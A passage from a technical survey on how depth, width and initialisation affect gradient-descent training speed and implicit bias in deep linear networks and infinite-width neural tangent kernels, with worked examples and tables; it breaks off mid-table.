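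These experiments again used the gas-sensor regression data, with one unit per hidden layer, so networks of every depth could represent the same functions. Arora and colleagues discounted their untuned runs, in which deeper networks trained faster under both squared and fourth-power loss. They then tried ten learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.5 and kept the fastest for each depth. With these rates, networks of depth 2 and 3 trained slightly slower than the one-layer model under squared loss, in line with Saxe and colleagues' findings, but much faster under fourth-power loss.

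Neighbouring rates in that search differ by a factor of two or five, so the small difference under squared loss could partly reflect the coarse grid. The difference under fourth-power loss is harder to attribute to the grid. These results come from one data set, though Arora and colleagues also saw a speed-up after inserting linear layers into a nonlinear image classifier.

Under the same fourth-power loss they trained networks of depth 4 and 8, and the starting weights again proved decisive. With every weight drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.01, the depth-4 network made no visible progress for about 65,000 iterations. The depth-8 network was still stuck after 100,000, and every learning rate they tried either left it stuck or made it diverge. Both networks stalled because their end-to-end vectors started very close to zero. The first layer has 128 weights and a length of about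 0.11, and each later layer is a single weight of about 0.01, so the end-to-end vector starts at a length of about 10⁻⁷ for depth 4 and 10⁻¹⁵ for depth 8.

Adding 1 to the diagonal entries of every weight matrix removed the stall. Both networks then improved immediately and overtook the one-layer model. With one unit per layer, this change also makes the network start close to the map that returns its first input, instead of close to zero. Some of the speed-up could come from this different start.

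AdaGrad and AdaDelta adapt the learning rate of each weight separately. On the fourth-power task, a depth-3 network trained by plain gradient descent was still faster than a one-layer model trained with either optimiser, after a learning-rate search for each. On the one-layer model, AdaGrad was even slower than plain gradient descent. Adam, which combines adaptive rates with momentum, trained the one-layer model much faster than plain gradient descent trained the deep network. Adam was faster still on networks of depth 2 and 3, but those runs all used its default learning rate, so they are open to the objection that Arora and colleagues raised against their own first plot.

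### Tasks with many weak directions

The mechanism in the two-weight example does not carry over to squared loss, where the gradient for w₁ shrinks only in proportion to the error in w₁, so a growing ‖W‖ can destabilise w₁. Watanabe and colleagues found another way for depth to help under squared loss, which depends on how a task's difficulty is spread across input directions.

In their model the input varies independently along d directions. Direction i has variance λᵢ = i^(−a), and the target is a linear function with weight βᵢ = i^(−b) on it. They define the task exponent as

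p = (a + 2b − 1)/a

Directions with variance below λ hold a share of the initial loss proportional to λᵖ. If p is small, much of the loss lies in low-variance directions, which gradient descent learns slowly. With a = 2, for example, b = 0.1 gives p = 0.6 and b = 0.9 gives p = 1.4. The boundary between hard and easy tasks is p = 1, below which the length of the target vector β grows without limit as d increases and above which it stays bounded.

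A one-layer model closes its error in direction i like e^(−λᵢt). At time t it has learned the directions with λᵢ well above 1/t, and the rest hold a loss proportional to t^(−p). Under gradient flow, a deep network differs mainly by the factor ‖W‖^(2−2/N). Watanabe and colleagues absorb this factor into a new clock, the reparameterised time τ, defined by

dτ/dt = ‖W‖^(2−2/N)

and prove that the loss falls as τ^(−p) at every depth. Depth changes only how fast τ runs compared with ordinary training time.

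That speed depends on how W grows. By time τ the network has learned roughly the first τ^(1/a) directions. The squares of their target weights add up to about τ^(1−p) when p < 1, to about log τ when p = 1, and to a constant when p > 1. So on a hard task ‖W‖² keeps growing like τ^(1−p), and the clock keeps accelerating:

dτ/dt ∝ τ^((1−p)(N−1)/N), which gives τ ∝ t^(N/[1+p(N−1)])

Putting this into τ^(−p) gives the loss in training time:

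loss ∝ t^(−pN/[1+p(N−1)]) for p < 1

loss ∝ t^(−p) for p > 1

At p = 1 exactly, the exponent is 1 at every depth, and extra layers add only a logarithmic correction. For p = 0.4 the formula gives:

| Depth N | Loss exponent | Increase in training time that cuts the loss tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 316 times |
| 2 | 0.57 | 56 times |
| 3 | 0.67 | 32 times |
| 4 | 0.73 | 24 times |

The exponent approaches 1 as N grows, so on a hard task no depth makes the loss fall faster than about 1/t. The power law ends once training reaches the weakest direction, and the remaining loss then falls exponentially in τ.

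These formulas measure t from the escape time, when the typical layer size ‖W‖^(1/N) has grown from its small initial value to order one. In the small-start simulations, with d = 2,048 and an initial scale of about 0.022, the escape time is about 4 units at depth 2, 45 at depth 3 and 2,048 at depth 4, ignoring constants. A one-layer model escapes almost immediately, and by time 2,048 its loss on a task with p = 0.4 would have fallen by a factor of about 21. The deeper network's steeper slope has to make up for that head start. In the simulations, the slope steepened with depth for p < 1 but not for p > 1, as predicted.

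A standard initialisation, with scale 1, avoids the wait. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the hard-task exponents still hold in this case for very large d. Their simulations used p = 0.4 and input dimensions d between 128 and 8,192. The loss fell faster in deeper networks, and the fitted exponents moved towards the predicted values as d grew, but more slowly in deeper networks. This is because each layer has to grow well beyond its starting size before the power law appears, and over the relevant stretch of training it grows only by a factor of about d^(a(1−p)/(2N)). In these runs, where a = 2.25, that factor at d = 8,192 is about 21 at depth 2 and 4.6 at depth 4. A depth-4 network would need d of about 67 million to match the growth at depth 2.

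Another experiment used CIFAR-5M, a set of about five million small colour images with 3,072 pixel values each. The task was to separate aeroplanes from everything else, and its measured exponent was about 0.478, which counts as hard. Networks of depth 1 to 4 started from the standard scale. The optimisation gap is exactly their squared loss minus that of the best linear predictor, and it shrank faster with each added layer. The curves for the different depths nearly coincided when plotted against τ. This is good evidence for the mechanism on real input statistics, although each curve comes from a single run and the model is still linear.

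The last test used ReLU networks with 2, 3 and 4 weight matrices on the synthetic tasks. Their function classes differ, but each can represent the linear target exactly, because two ReLU units can pass a number of either sign through a layer. The lowest possible loss is therefore zero for all of them, so the whole loss is optimisation gap. For p = 0.6, the deeper networks had the lower loss late in a run of 100,000 steps. For p = 1.4, the loss curves converged and crossed, and no depth was consistently better. Watanabe and colleagues call the agreement qualitative and say the distinction is less pronounced than in linear networks. They again ran each setting only once.

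### The disagreement over the exponent

A year earlier, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, reached a different conclusion for the same kind of power-law task. In their theory, the loss of wide linear networks that learn features falls as t^(−2p/(1+p)) when p < 1 and as t^(−p) when p ≥ 1, where p is the exponent they write as β. On hard tasks (p < 1), this is faster than the t^(−p) of a one-layer model, but the exponent of t is the same for every network with at least one hidden layer.

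The two formulas agree at N = 2, where both give 0.57 for p = 0.4. At N = 5, they give 0.57 and 0.77 for the same p. Bordelon and Pehlevan call this depth 4 because they count hidden layers.

The difference comes from one step of the derivation. Bordelon and Pehlevan model the error in each direction as decaying at a rate λᵢK(t), where K is a common factor that grows as the layers' weights grow. They assume K rises as a power of time and solve for the exponent consistent with the resulting learning curve. To do this, they take the relation between K and the weights from an earlier analysis of two-layer networks. Watanabe and colleagues object that this relation changes with depth. Each term of K involves one layer in a two-layer network but the product of N − 1 layers in a network of depth N, so K responds more strongly to weight growth in deeper networks. Redoing the calculation with K ∝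 ‖W‖^(2−2/N) gives their depth-dependent exponent, which equals the older one when N = 2.

The objection looks algebraically right, but the settings differ, as Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge. Bordelon and Pehlevan let the width go to infinity under µP (maximal update parameterisation), a scaling that preserves feature learning in wide networks, with ordinary random starting weights. They also assume weak feature learning, so that K is a constant plus a small growing term. Watanabe and colleagues prove their result for widths comparable to d and use the standard parameterisation. Bordelon and Pehlevan report that their exponent fits their hard-task simulations well. Those simulations could fall short of the asymptotic slope, since Watanabe and colleagues found that deep networks reach it only at very large d, but nobody has tested both theories on the same long simulations.

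### Counting stable steps

The exponents in the table describe gradient flow. In each experiment, Watanabe and colleagues used the same learning rate at every depth, 0.01 in the small-start simulations and 0.002 on CIFAR-5M. This doesn't change the slope of a power law, because rescaling time only shifts the curve sideways on logarithmic axes. But the experiments don't show how much faster each network could have trained with its own learning rate.

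Their equations can be used to estimate this. Under squared loss, the steepest curvature of the deep network is at least λ₁‖W‖^(2−2/N), where λ₁ is the largest input variance, so a stable learning rate is at most 2/(λ₁‖W‖^(2−2/N)). A step at rate η advances the clock τ by η‖W‖^(2−2/N). The factors of ‖W‖ cancel, so a stable step advances τ by at most 2/λ₁ at any depth. A one-layer model at its largest stable rate already advances τ by 2/λ₁ per step from the start. Since the loss falls as τ^(−p) at every depth, extra layers cannot improve the exponent when loss is measured against gradient steps and every network uses its best stable rate.

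In the small-start simulations λ₁ was 1, so the one-layer model could have used a rate almost 200 times as high as 0.01. For p = 0.6 the target vector has a length of about 24. As a depth-4 network nears the target, ‖W‖^(2−2/N) approaches 115, and a step at rate 0.01 advances τ by about 1.1, more than half the limit. The common rate was therefore far too low for the one-layer model but close to the practical maximum for the deepest network late in training. On CIFAR-5M the one-layer model was trained at about a thousandth of its limit. This estimate treats the stability limit as strict, although gradient descent can sometimes oscillate above it without diverging. It also ignores the noise of small batches, which may force a low rate on every network. Where something other than curvature keeps the learning rate low, the gain from depth on hard tasks can be real.

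The argument depends on squared loss, whose curvature along a direction stays the same after the network has learned that direction. Under fourth-power loss, the curvature shrinks with the square of the error, so a direction that has nearly converged stops limiting the step size. This fits the tuned runs of Arora and colleagues, in which depth hurt slightly under squared loss but helped a lot under fourth-power loss on the same data.

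## Width, initialisation and the solution reached in linear networks

The end-to-end equation contains a linear network's depth but not its hidden widths. Arora and colleagues concluded that only depth matters for optimisation, and their test on gas-sensor data supported this, with hidden layers of 1 unit and of 100 units giving similar loss curves at depths 2 and 3. However, Du and Hu (2019) proved in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that gradient descent trains deep linear networks efficiently from ordinary random weights if the layers are wide enough. They also cited a proof that very narrow networks can take exponentially long to train.

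These findings are compatible because they concern different starting weights. The equation describes how the end-to-end matrix W moves from a given starting point when the layers are balanced. Width affects the starting point that random initialisation gives W and how far the layers are from balance. Both effects are small with two or three layers and small weights, but with many layers and weights of standard size they can determine whether the network trains.

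### Exponential time at width 1

The proof that Du and Hu cited comes from *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018). Shamir's networks have one input, one output and one unit per hidden layer, so W is a product of N weights. Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme that keeps signals the same size on average, draws each weight with mean 0 and variance 1. Gaussian weights drawn this way have an average absolute value of about 0.8, so their product averages about 0.8ᴺ in absolute value, which is about 0.1 at depth 10 and 0.00001 at depth 50. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is also tiny.

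For losses such as (W + 1)², Shamir proves that gradient descent almost always needs a number of steps exponential in N to get near the minimum, even with an exponentially large learning rate. Starting every weight near 1 does not help, because the product W has to pass through zero to reach −1. All the weights shrink together, and the gradient becomes exponentially small before one of them changes sign.

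Wider networks often avoid this trap, since a matrix can go around zero to reach another matrix. Shamir tested 25 × 25 layers at depths 2 to 8, with minus the identity as the target. Training time appeared to grow exponentially with depth when the weights started from Xavier initialisation or very close to the identity, but not when the random perturbation of the identity was larger. After trying other objectives, Shamir judged the slow-down "not particularly common" in higher dimensions.

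### How much width is enough

Du and Hu considered squared loss and Gaussian weights with Xavier scaling. Let r be the rank of the input data, k the number of outputs and κ the condition number of XᵀX, ignoring zero eigenvalues, where the columns of X are the training inputs. If the size of the target map is bounded, and ignoring logarithmic factors, a hidden width of order

N · r · k · κ³

is enough. With high probability, gradient descent then brings the loss within ε of its minimum in a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε). A one-layer model has the same guarantee, so width protects the deep network from the cost of depth but does not make it faster than the shallow one. The learning rate must also shrink in proportion to 1/N, as Saxe and colleagues found.

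Du and Hu track a matrix P that determines how fast each part of the training error shrinks. They show that the condition number of P stays below about 10κ throughout training, so no part of the error shrinks much more slowly than it would in the one-layer model.

Earlier work left open whether the width it required was the smallest possible. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) largely settled how the required width depends on depth. It considers a network of depth N with Gaussian initial weights, in which no layer, including input and output, is wider than about N^(1−γ) for some γ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 0.9, the loss then stays between 0.4 and 0.6 times the squared size of the targets for a number of steps exponential in N^γ. To avoid this delay, width must grow almost in proportion to depth.

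This requirement disappears when the starting weights are random orthogonal matrices. A width of order κ²k times the stable rank of the data, which is never more than r, is then sufficient, provided the width is also at least the number of inputs. This bound does not contain N.

Hu and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 examples and 10 outputs, using depths from 1 to 700 and widths from 10 to 1,000. The width at which training began to work grew linearly with depth for Gaussian weights but was roughly independent of depth for orthogonal weights. Du and Hu's formula is very conservative here. Random data of this shape has a κ of about 1.7, so the formula gives over 1,400 units at depth 2, even without its unspecified constant.

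### Why products of Gaussian matrices go wrong

A Gaussian layer of width m with this scaling multiplies a signal's squared length by a random factor with mean 1. The logarithm of this factor is negative on average, and the logarithms add across layers, so the typical length falls roughly as e^(−N/2m) over N layers. Rare, very large outcomes keep the mean squared length at its initial value. The table gives the typical length after 100 Gaussian layers for a signal of initial length 1.

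| Width | Typical length after 100 layers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |

Different directions also shrink at different rates. In a product of 2 × 2 Gaussian matrices, each layer typically multiplies the larger singular value by 0.75 and the smaller by 0.37. Their ratio therefore doubles with each layer, reaching about a thousand after 10 layers and a million after 20. Orthogonal layers avoid both the shrinkage and the growing ratio.

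Even with large width, a long product of square Gaussian matrices still has some tiny singular values, but only r input directions and k output directions matter for the training loss. Du and Hu show that when m is large compared with N, the partial products stretch or shrink these directions by at most about 20 per cent.

Their proof also bounds how far each layer moves during training. This bound does not grow with width, whereas the size of a layer's starting weights grows as √m. A very wide network therefore fits the data while its weights barely change relative to their starting size, and P, its neural tangent kernel on the training inputs, barely changes either. In this kernel regime, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In the alternative, feature learning, the hidden layers change substantially.

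### Scale, imbalance and the training regime

Increasing width is only one way to reach the kernel regime. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relative size of the weights in different layers can have the same effect in a network with a single hidden unit. Let w₂ be the output weight, W₁ the input weights and W = w₂W₁ their product, and let δ = w₂² − ‖W₁‖² be the imbalance between the layers. The paper derives the preconditioner for any δ, which multiplies the part of the gradient along W by √(δ² + 4‖W‖²) and the perpendicular part by ½(δ + √(δ² + 4‖W‖²)).

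For W = (2, 0), G = (1, 1) and imbalances of 0, 3 and −3, this gives the steps (4, 2), (5, 4) and (5, 1) found earlier for three networks that compute the same function. The next table shows how the multipliers change as W grows. The first number in each pair is for the direction along W, and the second is for the perpendicular directions.

| Imbalance δ | ‖W‖ = 0.1 | ‖W‖ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 and 10.0 | 10.8 and 10.4 |
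| 0 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 4 and 2 |
| −10 | 10.0 and 0.001 | 10.8 and 0.4 |

With δ = 10, the multipliers hardly change and are nearly equal, so the network trains like a one-layer model with ten times the learning rate, which is the kernel regime. With δ = 0, the multipliers grow twentyfold and the network learns features. With δ = −10, the network quickly fits what it can along its starting direction, then turns slowly towards the target over a time proportional to |δ|. Kunin and colleagues call this the delayed rich regime, where "rich" means feature learning. They conclude that linear networks learn features quickly only from a balanced start, although ReLU networks can behave differently.

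Overall scale also matters. Kunin and colleagues cite an earlier result that if a network's output starts at zero, multiplying it by a large enough constant pushes training into the kernel regime, where the weights need to change only slightly to fit the data.

When a network has several outputs, its hidden width also affects the regime. If the hidden layer of a two-layer network is at least as wide as both the input and the output, a strong imbalance of either sign leads to the kernel regime. If its width lies between the two, only one sign leads to the kernel regime, and the other generally delays feature learning. The function class is the same in both cases, so two networks with the same imbalance can train in different regimes just because their widths differ.

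Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the two-layer case with several outputs exactly, for whitened inputs and initial weights where W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is λ times the identity. A mode of strength s evolves at the exponential rate √(s² + λ²/4). With λ = 0, modes of strength 4 and 1 have rates of 4 and 1, so the network learns the strong mode much earlier. With λ = 20, the rates are 10.8 and 10.0, so the network learns both at almost the same time. They also show that very wide networks with LeCun initialisation, a common scheme similar to Xavier's, start close to this form, so a wide network with standard weights can start far from balance (λ = 0).

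These results assume gradient flow. With finite steps, the imbalance shrinks during training. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, study this effect in two-layer networks with one input and one output. They find that larger learning rates shrink the imbalance more, though it almost never reaches zero. Convergence is slower when less imbalance is left, because imbalance keeps the weights away from the flat region around zero. The learning rate therefore affects the regime as well as the speed of training.

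### Which solution training reaches

If a model has more input features than training examples, many linear functions usually fit the data perfectly. Linear networks of every depth can then reach a training loss of zero, but they may learn different functions.

Suppose there is one training example, with input (1, 0) and target 1. Every end-to-end vector W = (1, b) fits it. Let W start at (0, 0.1). The gradient always points along the first coordinate, so a one-layer model leaves b at 0.1. For a balanced network of depth N, Watanabe and colleagues use the variable Z = W/‖W‖^(1−1/N). Gradient flow changes only the first coordinate of Z. The second coordinate keeps its starting value of 0.1^(1/N), which determines the final b.

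| Depth N | Final b from (0, 0.1) | Final b from (0, 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

All eight networks fit the example exactly, but they give different answers to the input (0, 1). Kunin and colleagues state the general rule for balanced layers. Gradient flow that starts at W₀ and fits the data picks the fitting solution that minimises

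N/(N + 1) · ‖W‖^((N+1)/N) − ‖W₀‖^(−(N−1)/N) · W₀Wᵀ

The first term favours short vectors and the second favours the starting direction. As the start shrinks to zero, every depth approaches the shortest fitting vector, but deeper networks approach it more slowly. This difference between depths depends on what the comparison holds fixed, because 0.1^(1/N) is also the typical size of a layer, so layers start larger in deeper networks. If the layers of every network start at the same small size, the final b is nearly the same at every depth.

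Kunin and colleagues show that in two-layer networks with several outputs and a uniform imbalance, the penalty on the singular values of W shifts from their sum of squares towards their sum as the imbalance goes to zero. Penalising the sum favours low-rank matrices.

The effect of depth is clearest in diagonal linear networks, which give each input its own chain of weights. The coefficient for an input is uᴰ − vᴰ, where D is the depth and u and v are two weights, so networks of every depth can represent every linear function. All weights start at α^(1/D), so every coefficient starts at zero and α sets the scale of the initial weights. At depth 1, gradient flow converges to the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data. At depth 2 or more, as α goes to zero, it converges to the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients). This norm favours sparse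 solutions, in which most coefficients are zero.

How small α must be depends strongly on depth, as Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, prove. Take one example with input (1, 0.9) and target 1, for which the smallest-ℓ1 solution is (1, 0). The accumulated gradient on the second coefficient is always 0.9 times that on the first. At depth 2, a coefficient grows exponentially with its accumulated gradient, so when the first is near 1, the second is about α^0.1. At depth 3, a coefficient grows roughly as α/(1 − z)³, where z is the accumulated gradient in suitable units. The first coefficient gets near 1 only when z is close to 1. The second is then at about z = 0.9 and has reached only about 1,000α. The second coefficient should be zero, and it actually ends at:

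| Scale α | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.0008 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.000001 |

In general, Matt and Stöger find that the distance from the smallest-ℓ1 solution shrinks in proportion to α^(1−ϱ) at depth 2 and to α at every greater depth. The constant ϱ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the data, is the most that the coefficients in use can shrink, in total, for each unit added to the unused ones while preserving the fit. In the example, it is 0.9. They prove matching lower bounds, so the distance does shrink more slowly at depth 2 than at depth 3. Adding layers beyond depth 3 improves only the constant in front of α, which for ϱ = 0.9 falls from about 1,000 at depth 3 to about 31 at depth 6.

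Matt and Stöger's simulations used 300 inputs, 60 examples and a true function with five non-zero coefficients. Without noise, ϱ was small enough for depth 2 to approach the sparse solution fairly quickly as the starting scale shrank. Noise in the targets pushed ϱ close to 1. At a noise level of 3 per cent, depth 2 still estimated the true coefficients less accurately than the smallest-ℓ1 solution at a starting scale of α = 10⁻⁷, while greater depths matched that solution from larger starting scales. Matt and Stöger computed these endpoints with an equivalent algorithm instead of training the networks, so the simulations do not show how long gradient descent would take to reach them.

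## The infinite-width kernel limit as a way to compare depths

Linear networks keep the function class fixed, but they can compute only linear functions. The second approach keeps the activation functions and lets the hidden layers become infinitely wide. In this limit, the outputs follow a linear differential equation during training, even though they are nonlinear functions of the input. Depth enters the equation only through a matrix whose eigenvalues determine how fast the network trains.

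### From moving weights to moving outputs

Let f(x) be the output of a network with a single output unit, and let θ be the list of all its weights and offsets. Suppose the loss is ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², summed over m training examples. (Averaging would only divide all the rates below by m.) Gradient flow moves the weights according to

dθ/dt = − Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output at x with respect to θ. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt, so

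df(x)/dt = − Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave Θ its name. Θ(x, x′) is large when changing the same weights moves the outputs at x and x′ in the same direction. When Θ(x, xᵢ) is large, correcting an error at xᵢ also moves the prediction at x.

This derivation is exact at any depth and width. However, Θ depends on the weights, so it starts at a random value and changes throughout training. The equation is easy to solve only if Θ stays constant.

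### Why the kernel freezes

A network with one hidden layer of n units shows why width helps. Let

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ · x)

where σ is the activation function and every weight starts as an independent standard Gaussian. The factor 1/√n is part of the NTK parameterisation. It does not affect which functions the network can represent. Differentiating with respect to all the weights gives

Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ σ(wⱼ · x) σ(wⱼ · x′) + (x · x′) (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ² σ′(wⱼ · x) σ′(wⱼ · x′)

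Both terms are averages over n random units, so as n grows they approach fixed values that don't depend on the particular random draw. Training barely changes these averages, because the gradient for any single weight contains the factor 1/√n, so each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√n. The output still changes by a finite amount, because each of the n units shifts it by about 1/n.

Jacot and colleagues proved that the same thing happens at every depth. They take the layers to infinite width one after another and assume a twice-differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU, though they do not think the assumption is strictly necessary. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, let all the hidden layers widen together and covered gradient descent with finite steps. They compared the network with its linearisation, the first-order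 Taylor expansion of f around the starting weights. If the learning rate is below 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel matrix, the outputs of the two models stay within order 1/√n of each other throughout training.

In practice, a finite network can train much like its linearisation. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer and its linearisation on all of CIFAR-10, and the training curves nearly matched. Narrower networks and higher learning rates can break the match. A frozen kernel also keeps the network's features fixed, which scalings such as µP avoid.

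### Training speed as a spectrum

Collect the training errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ in a vector e, and write Θ for the m × m matrix of kernel values between training inputs. With a frozen kernel, the equation for the outputs becomes

de/dt = − Θe

Each eigenvector of Θ is a pattern of errors across the examples. The part of e along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the other parts. With finite steps, the calculations for a quadratic loss hold exactly, with the eigenvalues of Θ as the curvatures. The largest stable learning rate is therefore 2/λmax, and the condition number of Θ limits how fast the slowest pattern can shrink.

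Jacot and colleagues used a network 10,000 units wide to estimate the three largest eigenvalues of the kernel on 512 MNIST digits, which were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The network therefore learns the first pattern about 42 times as fast as the second. The first pattern is almost the same for every digit, so the network quickly learns to shift all its outputs together and only then begins to tell digits apart. Raising the scale of the offsets from 0.1 to 1 made the gap between the first two eigenvalues about ten times as large without changing the function class.

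In this limit, the lowest possible training loss is zero for every network with at least one hidden layer (depth 2 or more), provided the inputs are distinct points on the unit sphere and the activation is not a polynomial. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel matrix then has no zero eigenvalues, so every pattern of errors decays to zero during training.

### What one more layer does to the kernel

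For a ReLU network without offsets, the kernel has a closed form. Let both inputs have length 1, let u be the cosine of the angle between them, and scale the weights so that signals keep their typical size from layer to layer. Two functions are needed:

A(u) = 1 − arccos(u)/π

B(u) = [u(π − arccos(u)) + √(1 − u²)]/π

A(u) is the probability that a random ReLU unit is in the same state, on or off, for both inputs. B(u) is the cosine between the two inputs' representations after a wide random layer. Let ρ be this cosine at successive depths, starting with ρ₁ = u and Θ₁ = u. Each further layer then gives

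ρ_(L+1) = B(ρ_L)

Θ_(L+1) = Θ_L · A(ρ_L) + ρ_(L+1)

where L is the depth. The second term in the last line comes from training the new output layer, and the first comes from training all the layers below it. For two identical inputs A and B are both 1, so Θ_L = L. Deeper networks therefore have larger kernels, and since multiplying the kernel by a number has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by it, they train faster at a shared learning rate for this reason alone. Jacot and colleagues warned for the same reason against comparing convergence by the number of steps.

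### Two inputs worked through

For two training inputs at right angles, u = 0. At depth 2, the first term of the recursion is zero and ρ₂ = B(0) = 1/π ≈ 0.318. The kernel matrix therefore has diagonal entries of 2 and off-diagonal entries of 0.318. At depth 3, A(0.318) ≈ 0.603 and B(0.318) ≈ 0.494, so the off-diagonal entries are 0.318 × 0.603 + 0.494 ≈ 0.686, and the diagonal entries are 3.

A 2 × 2 matrix with a on the diagonal and b elsewhere has eigenvalues a + b and a − b. The larger one corresponds to errors that are equal on both inputs, and the smaller one to errors that are equal in size but opposite in sign. The eigenvalues are 2.32 and 1.68 at depth 2, and 3.69 and 2.31 at depth 3.

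At a shared learning rate of 0.1, the depth-3 network needs about 18 steps to reduce the slow error to 1 per cent of its initial size, and the depth-2 network needs about 25. The ranking reverses when each network uses its own best rate, 2/(λmin + λmax), which shrinks both errors equally fast. Each step then leaves 16 per cent of the error at depth 2 and 23 per cent at depth 3. Depth 2 does better because its ratio of smallest to largest eigenvalue is higher (0.73 against 0.63), and this ratio limits how much a stable step can reduce the slow error.

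However, neither result holds for all data. The next table adds a second pair of inputs that are nearly parallel (their cosine is 0.9).

| Depth | Smallest eigenvalue, u = 0 | Ratio, u = 0 | Smallest eigenvalue, u = 0.9 | Ratio, u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 2.94 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 6.84 | 0.52 | 4.19 | 0.26 |

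For the nearly parallel pair, reducing both errors to 1 per cent takes about 27 steps at depth 2 and about 20 at depth 3, even when each network uses its best learning rate. The network has to give different outputs to two similar inputs, and extra ReLU layers make the kernel better at separating them. For orthogonal inputs, the linear model already has the ideal kernel, the identity matrix, and extra layers can only make the inputs look more alike. In the kernel regime, the effect of depth on training speed therefore depends on how close together the inputs are.

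### The same space of functions at every depth

All the networks in the table with a hidden layer can fit both examples, but we can infer little from this about which functions they can learn in general. The usual way to describe which functions a kernel can learn is through its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a set of functions with a norm that measures how hard each function is for the kernel to fit.

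For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, the eigenfunctions of these kernels are the spherical harmonics, which generalise sines and cosines on a circle. Each harmonic has a frequency k, and μₖ is the kernel's eigenvalue at that frequency. A function with coefficients aₖ at frequency k belongs to the RKHS if the sum of aₖ²/μₖ is finite, and that sum is its squared norm. Two kernels whose eigenvalues shrink at the same rate, up to constant factors, therefore have the same RKHS.

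Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, proved that μₖ shrinks as k^(−d) at every depth from 3 upwards, and at depth 2 for the frequencies where μₖ is not zero. Doubling the frequency therefore multiplies the learning time by about 2ᵈ at any of these depths.

The recursion shows where the result comes from. The decay depends on how the kernel behaves as the two inputs come together, so set u = 1 − t for a small t. Then A(u) ≈ 1 − (√2/π)√t and B(u) ≈ 1 − t. To leading order B leaves the gap t unchanged, so every layer contributes the same square-root term. Adding up these terms gives

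Θ_L ≈ L − [L(L − 1)/2] · (√2/π) · √t

Bietti and Bach show that a term of the form t^ν produces eigenvalues of order k^(−d−2ν+1). Here ν is ½ at every depth, so the eigenvalues are of order k^(−d). Depth changes only the coefficient in front, which is proportional to 1, 3, 6 and 10 at depths 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, independently reached the same conclusion by studying the kernel's power series. They also showed that this RKHS is the same as that of the Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), a standard kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs. So in this limit, a fully connected ReLU network with a hundred layers can learn the same set of functions as a kernel with no layers.

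The constants still affect learning speed. Dividing the kernel by L allows for the larger learning rate that a smaller kernel permits. The coefficient of the square-root term is then proportional to (L − 1)/2, which is nine times as large at depth 10 as at depth 2. Deeper networks therefore learn sufficiently high frequencies faster, and assign smaller norms to functions that contain them. The nearly parallel inputs in the table are a small example, since a function has to change quickly to take different values on them.

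The equality also fails at some odd frequencies if the two-layer network has no offsets. ReLU(u) is the sum of u/2 and |u|/2, so such a network is a linear function plus an even function (one that takes the same value at x and −x). Its kernel has eigenvalue zero at the frequencies 3, 5, 7 and so on, and training never reduces errors there. Adding a third layer removes this restriction, as does adding offsets that start at zero. Comparing depths 2 and 3 without offsets would therefore mix a difference in capacity with the difference in training speed.

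Bietti and Bach also fitted the exact kernels to 50,000 images from each of two data sets. On MNIST, the NTK's test accuracy was 98.49, 98.53, 98.49 and 98.46 per cent at depths 2 to 5. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, it fell from 90.65 to 90.50 per cent over the same depths. These numbers come from solving the regression directly, so they reflect which functions the kernels favour, not how long gradient descent takes to find them.

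### Where the equality stops

The equality depends on whether the activation function has a kink or some other break in its derivatives at zero. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, worked out the RKHS for a wide range of activations on the sphere. The table assumes that the network has offsets.

| Activation | RKHS of the NTK as depth L varies |
|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, SELU | The same at every depth from 2 upwards |
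| Polynomial of degree m | Polynomials of degree up to m^(L−1) |
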